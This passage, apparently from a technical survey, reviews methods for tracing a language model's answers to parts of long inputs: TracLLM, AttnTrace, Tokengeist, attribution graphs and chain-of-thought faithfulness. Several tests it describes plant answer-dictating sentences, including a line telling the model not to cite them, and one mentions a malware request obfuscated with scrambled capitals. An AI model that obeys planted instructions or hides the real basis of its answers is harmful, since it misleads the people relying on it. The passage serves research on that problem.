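A small nudge can be a poor guide to a large change. The function log(1 + eᶻ) has a slope of about 0.00005 at z = −10, yet moving z from −10 to 2 raises its value from almost 0 to 2.1. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use a function of this kind to argue that gradients can miss influence entirely. Their own method also measures curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. For input token i and one predicted token, the score is

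Mᵢ · (½Sᵢ + ½Iᵢ)

Mᵢ is the share of attention flow that reaches the predicted token from token i. It accounts for the size of the copied vectors as well as the attention weights. Sᵢ is the curvature, and Iᵢ is how much masking token i changes the model's predictions.

HETA is slow on long texts. It took 1,230 seconds to process 1,000 examples of 2,048 tokens each, and each score explains only one token of output. Splitting the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens cut the time to 690 seconds but lowered accuracy from 0.58 to 0.54, on a measure of how fast the prediction degrades when researchers delete tokens in order of their scores. Simplifying the curvature calculation as well cut the time to 580 seconds. For this version the paper reports an accuracy of 0.55 in one place and 0.59 in another, a gap as large as the loss from windowing, so the exact size of that loss is uncertain.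 Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that windows may miss rare interactions across the whole text, which someone investigating a long file may be looking for.

Using attention weights takes even less extra computation, because the model already computes them. The usual method averages them over all heads and layers and adds up the averages for the tokens in each passage. As explained earlier, a weight shows where a head copied from, not whether the copy affected the answer. How much this matters depends on the model. In the ContextCite tests, averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, so an investigator who has checked the method on one model can't assume that it works on another.

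### Reaching tens of thousands of words

The TracLLM method makes removal practical on longer inputs by searching from coarse to fine. It splits the context into groups of passages, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, halves them and repeats until every group is a single passage. With 184 passages and K = 5, it starts with eight groups of 23 and needs about six rounds. If it discards a group in an early round, it does not reconsider those passages later.

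TracLLM scores the groups with three methods (leave-one-out, each group alone, and sampled Shapley values) and takes the highest score for each passage. It also averages only the largest fifth of the increases that enter a Shapley value, because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning causes an increase only when the other passages in the chain are already present. These changes help find the right passages, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect, so they rank the passages without showing each one's share of that effect.

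Wang and colleagues prove that their search, when it uses Shapley values, finds all the responsible passages if any one of them is enough or if all of them are necessary (the two columns of the table above). The proof requires K to be at least the number of responsible passages. It doesn't cover mixtures, such as a file where the model needs the income rule and either the payslip or the tax form.

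To measure accuracy, the researchers took 100 documents from NarrativeQA, a collection of long stories with questions, and inserted a sentence dictating a particular answer at five random places in each, so they knew which passages caused the answer. Documents in the collection average 18,409 words, and the researchers split them into 100-word passages. Each method then selected five passages as the causes of an answer by Llama 3.1 8B. Precision is the share of selected passages that were correct, and recall is the share of correct passages that were selected. Recall is lower than precision because an inserted sentence can span two passages, which makes more than five passages correct.

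| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.05 | 0.05 | 11 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.21 | 0.18 | 464 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1,043 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.93 | 0.82 | 4,280 |
| ContextCite, 500 trials | 0.78 | 0.69 | 648 |
| Each passage alone | 0.95 | 0.83 | 5 |
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 0.84 | 645 |

Leave-one-out did badly because, as explained above, the document still contained four other copies of the planted sentence. Showing the model each passage alone was almost as accurate as TracLLM and more than a hundred times faster, but the test favoured this method because each planted sentence was enough by itself to produce the answer. In a second test, on Wikipedia-based documents of about 11,000 words, the researchers planted two sentences that produced the answer only in combination. Showing passages alone then found 14 per cent of the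 right passages, while TracLLM found 95 per cent. In an ordinary document, nobody knows beforehand whether one passage was enough or several acted together, so TracLLM is the safer choice, though it takes ten minutes longer.

The second test used GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, so the researchers replaced the probability of the response with the word overlap between the model's new and old answers. This measure is coarser, but it lets the method work using only the model's text output.

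*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights instead and corrects two of their faults. Most tokens in an important passage get little attention, so AttnTrace averages the attention on only the few tokens in each passage that get the most. Attention also splits among passages that could each produce the answer, so AttnTrace runs the model on random subsets of the passages, where those passages are less likely to appear together, and averages the scores. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need several Wikipedia articles, it reached a precision and recall of 0.95, against 0.80 for TracLLM, and took about 10 seconds per answer, against over 100 for TracLLM.

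The NarrativeQA documents are between 23,000 and 31,000 tokens long by Google's ratio of tokens to words, or about 3 per cent of the largest context windows. Sampled Shapley values scale especially badly because a longer text requires more runs, and each run takes longer. An estimate from a single document suggests that they require 18 times as much computation as TracLLM at 40,000 words.

### Tracing an answer through earlier turns

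In a conversation, much of the model's input is its own earlier text. When an investigator attributes the last sentence of a response, the earlier sentences stay in the input. If one of them already says that the income is 1,900 euros, removing the payslip may hardly affect the final "no", and the attribution then traces the answer to that sentence but not to the payslip.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service. A model tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. This claim rests on the model's earlier conclusion that the customer qualifies, which rests on the customer's health reason and an entry in the booking record. Averaged attention, applied once, gives its highest score to the message confirming the cancellation, even though that message doesn't mention insurance.

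The Tokengeist method applies an attribution method repeatedly. It scores all earlier turns for the claim and follows the best three. If one of them is a user's message, the trace ends there. If it is the model's own message, Tokengeist attributes that message to still earlier turns. If it is the output of a tool, the trace continues from the message in which the model called the tool. By default this goes on for up to eight steps. (The same idea can apply to the sentences of a written chain of reasoning.)

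Tang and colleagues tested it on 3,592 claims from two collections of conversations in which models use tools. In the harder collection, TauBench, conversations average 27 turns. Averaged attention in Llama 3.1 8B found 18.6 per cent of the original sources when applied once and 89.1 per cent when applied repeatedly. The score for the links between turns rose from 20.3 to 52.5 out of 100. Repeated attention took 1.2 seconds per claim. Repeated ContextCite, which runs the model 64 times per use, took 70 seconds per claim on average and 817 at worst. On the easier collection, ConFETTI, link scores ranged across models from 65.1 to 67.0 for repeated ContextCite and from 65.7 to 73.0 for repeated attention.

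AttnTrace did very well on HotpotQA, but it scored lower on the links than plain averaged attention in both collections. Its accuracy in finding planted sentences evidently doesn't carry over to ordinary conversations.

These results concern where information came from, which isn't quite the same as what caused the model's words. GPT-4.1 wrote the TauBench conversations, but the attention weights came from smaller open models that read them afterwards. When Tang and colleagues had the smaller models rewrite the conversations, repeated tracing still performed best, though only some of the claims could be used. A method that only compares the meanings of sentences, without looking inside any model, also found 76.5 per cent of the sources in TauBench when applied repeatedly, but it scored only 14.7 on the links. High recall of sources is therefore weak evidence that a method has found causes.

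### Inputs that nobody would write

Every removal-based method tests the model on altered text. ContextCite drops half the sentences on average, which leaves pronouns without their nouns and conclusions without their premises. Removal also shortens the input and moves later passages forward, and either change alone can affect accuracy, as Du and colleagues showed. The response might therefore become less likely because the text is fragmented, even if the model didn't need the missing sentence.

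An investigator can respond by checking the scores against removals not used in the fit, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did. If the scores predict those effects too, the fragments haven't made the model erratic. But the same weights may not hold when only one or two sentences are missing from the file. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also mention replacing a passage with a placeholder, which could keep the other passages in position. Removing whole documents is less of a problem, because banks do receive loan files without a March payslip and it is sensible to ask how the model would answer one.

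### The size of the unit

Attribution scores depend on how the investigator divides the input. If the payslip and the tax form are separate units, leave-one-out gives both 0. If they are in the same annex and the annex is the unit, the annex gets 1. Shapley values also depend on the division. Three separate passages that state the same fact get a third each. If the investigator merges two of them into one unit, that unit gets a half instead of two thirds, and the remaining passage also gets a half.

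Small units are easier for people to check, but they can separate pieces of evidence that are needed together. One sentence may name a person and the next state the fact, and neither supports the claim alone. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how unit size affected citations that models wrote themselves. Four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters answered 585 queries about long documents, which the researchers had divided into numbered chunks of 1 to 32 sentences. Another model judged whether the cited chunks supported each statement. The researchers compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Citation quality was lowest with the smallest chunks and, in 12 of 16 comparisons, highest with chunks of four or eight sentences. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama cited four to seven sentences, it scored 0.51 with single-sentence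 chunks and 0.69 with four-sentence chunks.

That study measured support and not causation, so the best size for citations needn't be the best size for attribution. In attribution, scores for different units don't contradict one another, because each describes a different removal. The bank can choose the unit that matches its question, such as whole documents if it wants to know what would have happened without the tax form. It can also start with large units and divide those that matter. But a score without its unit means little. (Scanned pages make the choice harder, since an image patch and a sentence have no common size.)

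### Checking an attribution without an answer key

Researchers rarely have an independent record of what caused an answer, so they have used several substitutes. One is to plant a sentence in the input so that the cause is known, but a sentence that dictates the answer is much easier to find than a paragraph that tipped a close decision. Tang and colleagues instead compared their traces with diagrams that other language models had drawn, mostly by majority vote, and they say that no true record exists for a conversation.

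HETA's developers joined story fragments to science passages and had two language models mark the words that answered a question. Their measure subtracts the score in the story from the score in the science passage. By their definition, the result can't exceed 1 because the scores in a paragraph add up to 1, but they report values up to 5.10 for HETA. This makes the size of HETA's lead over other methods hard to interpret.

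Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer a good way to test attributions without an answer key. If an attribution claims that a passage caused the response, anyone who can run the model can remove the passage and see whether the response changes. This makes attributions easier to test than most explanations, but the result still depends on what the investigator removes. Leave-one-out scores each passage by the effect of removing it alone, so it is correct by definition when the test removes one passage at a time, even if it gives both the payslip and the tax form a score of zero. Removing the two together shows that they did affect the response. An attribution is therefore most informative when it is reported with the removals whose effects it predicts correctly, which should include removals of several passages at once.

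For closed models, the AttnTrace paper proposes using an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B as a stand-in. This can show which passages would lead the stand-in to the same answer, but the original model may not have relied on those passages. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that models differ in how readily they follow the documents they are given.

### Citations that the model writes

Many assistants add references to their answers, and readers can easily mistake these for evidence of what caused the answer. A model generates citations the same way it generates the rest of its text, so a citation may point to a passage that supports a statement even though the model wrote the statement for another reason. If the model misread a passage, it may have nothing to cite, while a causal method would point to the misread passage.

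The TracLLM tests show how far the passages a model cites can differ from those that caused its answer. When GPT-4o had to cite the passages that supported the planted answers in the NarrativeQA documents, its precision was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for TracLLM. A planted command to give a certain answer causes that answer but isn't evidence for it. In another test, on HotpotQA, the planted passages stated a false fact, so they both caused the answer and appeared to support it. There GPT-4o's precision was 0.88 and TracLLM's was 0.80. But when the researchers added a line to the planted passages asking the model not to cite them, GPT-4o's precision dropped to 0.55, even though the passages still led to the same answer.

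Citations take a few seconds at most and require no access to the model's internals. A reader who wants to know whether a statement is true also needs supporting evidence more than an account of what caused the statement. But checking for support can be combined with finding causes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasoned that a statement is probably wrong if the sentences that caused it don't support it. They gave Llama 3 8B the sentences that ContextCite had identified as causes of its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two collections, the model separated its right answers from its wrong ones substantially better this way than when it checked them against the whole context.

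## Tracing the computation that links distant parts of an input

If removing the March payslip changes the model's refusal to an approval, the bank knows that the payslip affected the decision. But it doesn't know how information about a figure on page 212 reached the model's computation at the end of the file, or what the model compared the figure with. To find out, a researcher must trace the computation through the model's components.

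The most developed method for tracing this computation produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their estimated influence on one another and on the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the method in detail and applies it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier commercial model. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, presents replications and extensions by groups including EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

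### Replacing the feedforward steps with features

Researchers usually can't read a feedforward step directly, because each of its units tends to respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the feedforward steps with many more units, only a few of which are active at once. These units are the features. Each one reads the residual stream at a single layer:

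a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

Here x is the residual stream vector, W_enc is a learned matrix, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. In the version the researchers prefer, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature can add to the output of the feedforward step in its own layer and in every later one. The imitated output of layer ℓ is then a sum over the features of all layers k up to ℓ:

ŷ_ℓ = Σₖ W_dec(k→ℓ) aₖ

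Training a transcoder minimises its imitation error plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most and checking which tokens it makes more likely.

The imitation is too inaccurate to replace the model. When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's feedforward steps with features, the most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they add the difference between the original and the imitation back in at every layer and position. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently.

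In one example, the model has to name Copenhagen's country. A simpler transcoder, trained separately for each layer, showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read, but if the model works through such a chain, the graph misdescribes the computation.

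### Measuring influence with attention held fixed

The next step is to measure how much each feature contributes to later ones. Ameisen and colleagues run the model once on the prompt, record its attention weights and treat them as constants from then on. They do the same with the factors that rescale the vectors. Everything that happens between two features is then multiplication by constants and addition, so the influence of feature s on feature t is simply

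A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activity of s and w is the combined strength of all the direct routes from s to t, including routes through attention heads. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming influences.

Suppose the loan model has a feature that responds to an amount below a requirement and has an activation threshold of 4. It receives 3 from the figure on the payslip, 2.5 from the income rule and −0.5 from everything else. The total is 5, so the feature is active. Without the payslip figure, the total would be 2 and the feature would be inactive.

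Besides features, the graph contains nodes for the input tokens, nodes for the most likely output tokens, and error nodes for the corrections that make the copy match the original. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In one test, a user wrote a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

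### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers take the size of every edge, ignore its sign, and rescale the edges that enter each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these values, the influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They then delete the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. How much this costs is measurable. Completeness estimates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, and counts both error nodes and deleted nodes as missing. For one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report these values:

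| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 55 nodes is small enough for a person to study, but it omits about 30 per cent of the input to the important nodes. The researchers then group similar features by hand, because they found no automatic method that could produce all the groupings they needed. Their simple published diagrams therefore depend on human judgement as well as calculation.

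### Testing the graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the corrected copy, so conclusions drawn from it about the original model are hypotheses. Researchers test them by changing a feature's activity in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 contained two main kinds of pathway. One kind computed the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the other estimated the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers could use the graph to correctly predict which part of the answer would change, but not to reliably predict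 the new digit.

Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the copy and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Predictions are therefore least reliable for the long chains of steps that a complicated answer is likely to require.

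These tests also hold attention fixed, so they can't show whether changing a feature would make a head attend somewhere else. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) let attention vary during its interventions on a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, but its graphs were computed with attention fixed. The paper gives this mismatch as a plausible reason for some of its failed predictions.

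The Anthropic researchers got useful insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published case studies come from that quarter. Most of the prompts were a sentence or a short exchange. Anthropic acknowledges that even on short, simple prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

### "Aunt Sally" and the multiple-choice question

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". In the attribution graph, strong edges run from features on the earlier "Sally" directly to the output. The graph shows that the model copied the name from its first appearance, but not why the attention heads involved attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad".

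The same thing happened when the model was asked what year the Second World War ended and chose (B) 1945 over 1776 and 1865. The graph linked the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model had picked that option.

In both cases, the method takes the attention weights as given, so it leaves the interesting part of the computation unexplained. This matters more as inputs get longer. If the loan file holds 40 payslips, a graph might show that the model copied 1,900 from page 212, but the bank would still want to know why the model used that payslip and ignored the one on page 215. The effects of position, padding and repetition described earlier also work at least partly through attention, so a method that freezes attention misses an important source of long-input failures.

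### Query-key attribution

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention as well. A head scores position j from position i by multiplying the query at i with the key at j. Both are linear transformations of the residual stream, so, leaving aside the division by √d and any rescaling, the score is

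score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ, where W = W_Qᵀ W_K

The researchers write each residual stream vector as a sum of active features plus a constant (the bias) and an error. For this they use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a vector from a small number of features. If feature m has activity aₘ and direction uₘ at the query position, and feature n has activity bₙ and direction vₙ at the key position, multiplying out gives

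score(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (uₘᵀ W vₙ) + terms that involve the bias or the errors

Each term in the double sum comes from one pair of features. If a query feature has an activity of 3, a key feature has an activity of 2 and their match under W is 0.5, the pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Researchers sort the terms by size to find which pairs made the head attend where it did.

They also need to know which heads to examine. For an edge between a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, the contribution of head h is

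aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ O_h V_h vₛ) · attention_h(pₛ, pₜ)

where V_h and O_h are the matrices that determine what the head copies, and pₛ and pₜ are the two positions. The last factor is the head's attention weight. A head gets a high value only if it attended to the source and also copied something that the target feature responds to.

For "Aunt Sally", the method shows copying in two stages. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the previous token and copy in the information that it was "Aunt". Their attention scores come mainly from a match between first-name features on "Sally" and features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it to the output.

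To test this, the researchers chose the heads that contributed most, between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. They reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the calculation of those heads' attention scores, so the heads could still copy the same information as before. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead, which is good evidence that the heads attended to "Sally" partly because of these features.

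On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features that mark a correct answer, which were active on the text of option B. They attended to these features more strongly when the context called for a choice between options. When the researchers weakened the features on B and strengthened them on A or C, the model's answer changed in ways that supported this mechanism. Query-key attribution thus helped explain why the heads attended to B, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question.

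The method also revealed a mechanism that a graph with frozen attention would have hidden. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The two cases differed mainly in the attention heads. One group of heads attends when the colour and object match, and another attends when they clash. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. When they replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in calculating the attention scores, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

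### What query-key attribution leaves out

The method explains scores, but the softmax turns scores into weights by comparing them across all positions. Suppose a token on the payslip scores 6, one rival token scores 4, and the rest score too low to matter. The payslip token gets 88 per cent of the attention. If the rival's score rises to 8, the payslip token's share falls to 12 per cent, though its own score and the terms that explain it stay the same. To explain the weight, an investigator therefore has to explain the rivals' scores too, and an input of 100,000 tokens has up to 99,999 rivals. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the rivals, or the negative terms, that matter.

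Heads may also compensate for one another. Kamath and colleagues had to change many heads at once to stop the model from copying "Sally". They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a head in a later layer starts to. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. This fits their explanation, but they left a closer study for later work. If they are right, the problem with the payslip and the tax form also arises inside the model. Switching off one head might change nothing because another takes over, so an investigator who tests heads one at a time could conclude that none matters.

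Distance is also difficult to account for because, in models that use RoPE, rotating the queries and keys adds positional information to the score that isn't in the residual stream the features describe. Kamath and colleagues think the method can accommodate this information, but they left the role of position in the "Sally" example for later work. With two aunts in the text, the model would presumably need position to choose the more recent one. The omission is serious for long inputs, where position bias is among the main things to explain.

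Switching from transcoders to sparse autoencoders also means that influence through the feedforward steps is no longer linear, so the measured effects may hold only for the exact prompt studied.

### How the problem grows with length and depth

An attention head computes one weight for every position paired with itself or an earlier position. An input of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 such pairs. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, which gives these totals if every head can attend to the whole input:

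| Tokens in the input | Weights per head | Weights in 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,050 | 5.2 million |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 51 billion |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 5.1 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 512 trillion |

Most of these attention weights are close to zero, and models such as Gemma 4 have fewer of them because many of their layers can attend only to nearby tokens. But researchers still have to calculate which weights matter before they can discard the rest. Query-key attribution adds to this work because each weight has its own table of feature pairs.

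The number of active features also grows with the length of the input. At Haiku's average of 235 per token, an input of 100 tokens has about 23,500 active features, and one of 100,000 tokens has about 23.5 million. Edges connect pairs of features, so making the input a thousand times longer can multiply the number of possible edges by a million.

The number of possible routes between features also grows exponentially with depth. In a graph built with transcoders, an edge can skip many layers, and at each layer in between the information can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream. With 32 heads per layer, there are 33 options at each layer, which gives 1,089 routes across two layers, about 39 million across five, and about 1.5 quadrillion across ten, without counting the different positions a route could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by inserting features after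 every layer, so that each edge crosses only one. The routes then become longer chains of nodes, which are easier to calculate, but people still have to read them.

These numbers are why most studies use short prompts. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses attribution graphs to judge whether code written by a small Gemma model is correct. It skips prompts longer than 550 characters (roughly 140 tokens by Google's ratio) and limits each graph to 8,192 feature nodes.

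### Looking for the few heads that matter

If only a few heads handle distant information, an investigator could ignore the rest. This was part of the appeal of retrieval heads when researchers described them in 2024. If 3 per cent of the 1,024 heads did all the copying of distant information, there would be 31 heads to study, but they would still have about 155 billion attention weights on an input of 100,000 tokens.

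Later results make the short list of heads less useful. If heads compensate for one another, the ones that copy a passage in an ordinary run may not be the only ones able to do it. Kamath and colleagues also label heads by what they do on the prompt under study, and don't expect them to play only that role on other text. Most importantly, identifying a retrieval head, like the first "Aunt Sally" graph, shows which component copied the passage but not why it copied that passage rather than another.

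### Training attention to be sparse

Another response is to change the model so that there is less to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every connection between two positions a gate that is either open or closed. The probability that the gate opens depends on the query and the key:

Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), otherwise 0

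where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model multiplies its usual attention weight by Aᵢⱼ, so a closed gate removes the connection entirely. Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, on condition that the model's prediction error stays below a set limit close to the original's.

On average, GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, kept 0.22 per cent of its connections. OLMo 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44 per cent. Prediction error rose slightly. The target for OLMo was 2.29, compared with 2.25 before, and the model largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks.

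The circuits were much smaller in the sparse models. Explaining 90 per cent of GPT-2's preference for the right letter in a copying task took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across all tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between components. In attribution graphs for GPT-2, each edge depended on 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs on average, and calculating which heads carried the edges in a graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

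It is unclear how far these gains extend to long inputs. The training sequences were 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. If a model with 1,024 heads kept 0.44 per cent of its connections at 100,000 tokens, it would still have about 22 billion connections. The share might well fall as the input grows, since a token doesn't necessarily need more sources in a longer text, but the experiment doesn't test this.

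Sparse training also changes how the model works, so an explanation of the sparse version doesn't apply to the original. The two versions of GPT-2 make similar predictions, but the original needs 61 heads for a task that the sparse version does with 9. A bank that used the original model to refuse a loan couldn't explain the refusal with a graph of the sparse version. It would have to make the decision with the sparse model, which is reasonable only if that model does equally well on long files.

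### Coarser graphs for realistic failures

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, give up features in order to trace longer inputs. Their question is why a model produced a particular wrong token and not a better one. They start from the difference between the two tokens' logits, which are the scores that the model converts into probabilities:

Δ = logit(wrong token) − logit(better token)

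They then pass this difference backwards through the layers, dividing it at each step among the vectors that contributed to it. This produces a graph with one node for each position at each layer. To save time, they calculate many of these divisions in a single backward pass, and they drop nodes and edges that receive very little of the difference.

The longest inputs come from GAIA2, a set of tasks in which a model acts as an assistant over many steps. They average 12,374 tokens and are far longer than the prompts in most work on attribution graphs. The models were small and open, with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

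The selection of cases limits what the results can show. Four language models proposed the first token at which each answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals. The researchers kept a case only if replacing that token put the model back on a correct path and the model had preferred the wrong token by a clear margin (Δ above 1, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable). Only 17 per cent of the 300 GAIA2 failures met these conditions, as did about a fifth of the 926 failures across all four benchmarks. The remaining failures may have had several plausible points of error, or none.

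Even among the selected cases, Tan and colleagues found the attributions informative for only some failures. Each node in their graph represents everything the model holds at one position and layer. A trace might therefore lead from the wrong answer to the vector for a payslip token at layer 12 without showing whether that vector carried the amount, the month or the employer's name. The researchers propose examining important parts of the graph in finer detail afterwards, but leave doing so systematically to future work.

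*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) keeps the features but reduces their number by averaging them over a whole turn of a conversation, so the resulting graph links turns instead of tokens. In one test, the researchers used a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) with 12 paragraphs, each containing a different instruction. They asked questions designed to depend on one paragraph each, such as a multiplication for the paragraph that required step-by-step solutions. They then calculated each paragraph's share of the influence and compared it with its share for a neutral request.

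Averaging makes long conversations manageable, but it discards the order of the tokens within a turn. In the loan case, it might show that the model relied on the applicant's second message, but not which figure in that message an attention head had copied.

### Whether an unreadable graph explains anything

A graph can pass every technical test and still be too large to read. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports a circuit with 347 nodes and 8,923 edges from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and acknowledges that this may exceed what people can interpret. The circuit is also far from complete, because it leaves out attention patterns and its transcoders fail to account for 15 to 20 per cent of the variation in what they imitate.

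Some researchers use language models to read attribution graphs. *ADAG* (2026) automatically describes graphs for Llama 3.1 8B. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated 1,000 graphs made from one- or two-sentence snippets of Wikipedia. The researchers reviewed the ten highest-rated graphs by hand and found two interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B had to continue a sentence about a highway that begins to follow "the North", and the next word was "Fork". Many features for rivers and streams were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote about a fork of the Flathead River, so the features may reflect a plan for later words.

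Automatic reading saves a lot of time, but it adds a step at which the explanation can go wrong. A fluent summary of a graph may be plausible but unfaithful, so it needs its own test by intervention. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes even when they labelled features for simple addition by hand. For example, they mistook a feature that responds to a 6 plus a 9 for one that responds to any sum ending in 5. They found these mistakes only because they could check every two-digit sum, and no such complete check is possible for features that respond to financial risk or politeness.

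Graphs that no person can read may still be acceptable as explanations. An explanation has to support predictions about changed inputs, and a program could use a huge graph to make them. If the predictions came true, the graph would have captured real causes. A bank could then ask the program specific questions, such as what would change if the payslip showed a higher figure, without looking at all the nodes.

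The bank can get the same prediction without a graph by changing the payslip and running the model again. A graph is useful if it lets people predict the model's behavior on many inputs from a few facts, which is harder when the graph is large. Attribution graphs are also limited because each describes a single prompt with its attention weights fixed. If someone swaps two annexes in the loan file, the attention weights change and the old graph no longer applies. Even a graph with a million accurate edges might therefore not help the bank predict the model's behavior in the case that first puzzled it.

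A small part of a graph can give a better explanation than the whole. For example, the claim that certain heads attend to whichever option carries the correct-answer features fits in one sentence, and it lets researchers predict what will happen if they move those features to another option. Kamath and colleagues tested the claim by moving the features. It explains one step of the answer well but doesn't explain other steps, and whether it applies beyond the prompts they tried is unknown.

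Narrowing the question first makes it more practical to trace the computation over a long file. If removing passages shows that the answer depends on the payslip and the income rule, an investigator with access to the model can trace only the connections between those two passages and the answer. This still leaves out how the rest of the file competes with them to influence the answer, and only the developer can trace a closed model.

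## Whether written reasoning explains the answer

Reading a model's chain of thought seems much easier than tracing its computation. The argument for treating the chain of thought as an explanation is that the model writes its steps in ordinary language before it answers, and produces every later token from a context that includes those steps. By this argument, anyone who reads the steps should learn what caused the answer.

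A sentence of written reasoning doesn't necessarily affect the answer, since attention heads can ignore it even though it is in the context. The reasoning may also leave out something that did affect the answer. So there are two properties to test. A model uses its reasoning if changing the reasoning would change the answer, and the reasoning is complete if it mentions every important cause.

Written reasoning can affect the answer without including everything that led to it. If changing the income figure in the loan model's written reasoning turns its refusal into an approval, the model used that figure. But the April payslip might show 2,100 euros, and the model might have used the March one instead because of the applicant's postcode, which its reasoning never mentions. Reasoning can also be complete but have no effect on the answer. This would happen if the model settled on a refusal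 as soon as it had read the file and then accurately listed all its grounds.

### Resampling one sentence at a time

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence of a chain of thought matters. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, giving 20 chains of thought that averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens.

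Earlier researchers had stopped a model after a given sentence and made it answer at once. This underrates a sentence that starts a useful line of work, because the model has no chance to do the work. Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish. They returned to the point just before a sentence S, had the model write a different sentence T and everything after it, and recorded the final answer. They did this 100 times for each sentence and compared the answers with those from 100 continuations that kept S:

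importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T instead of S, T unlike S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

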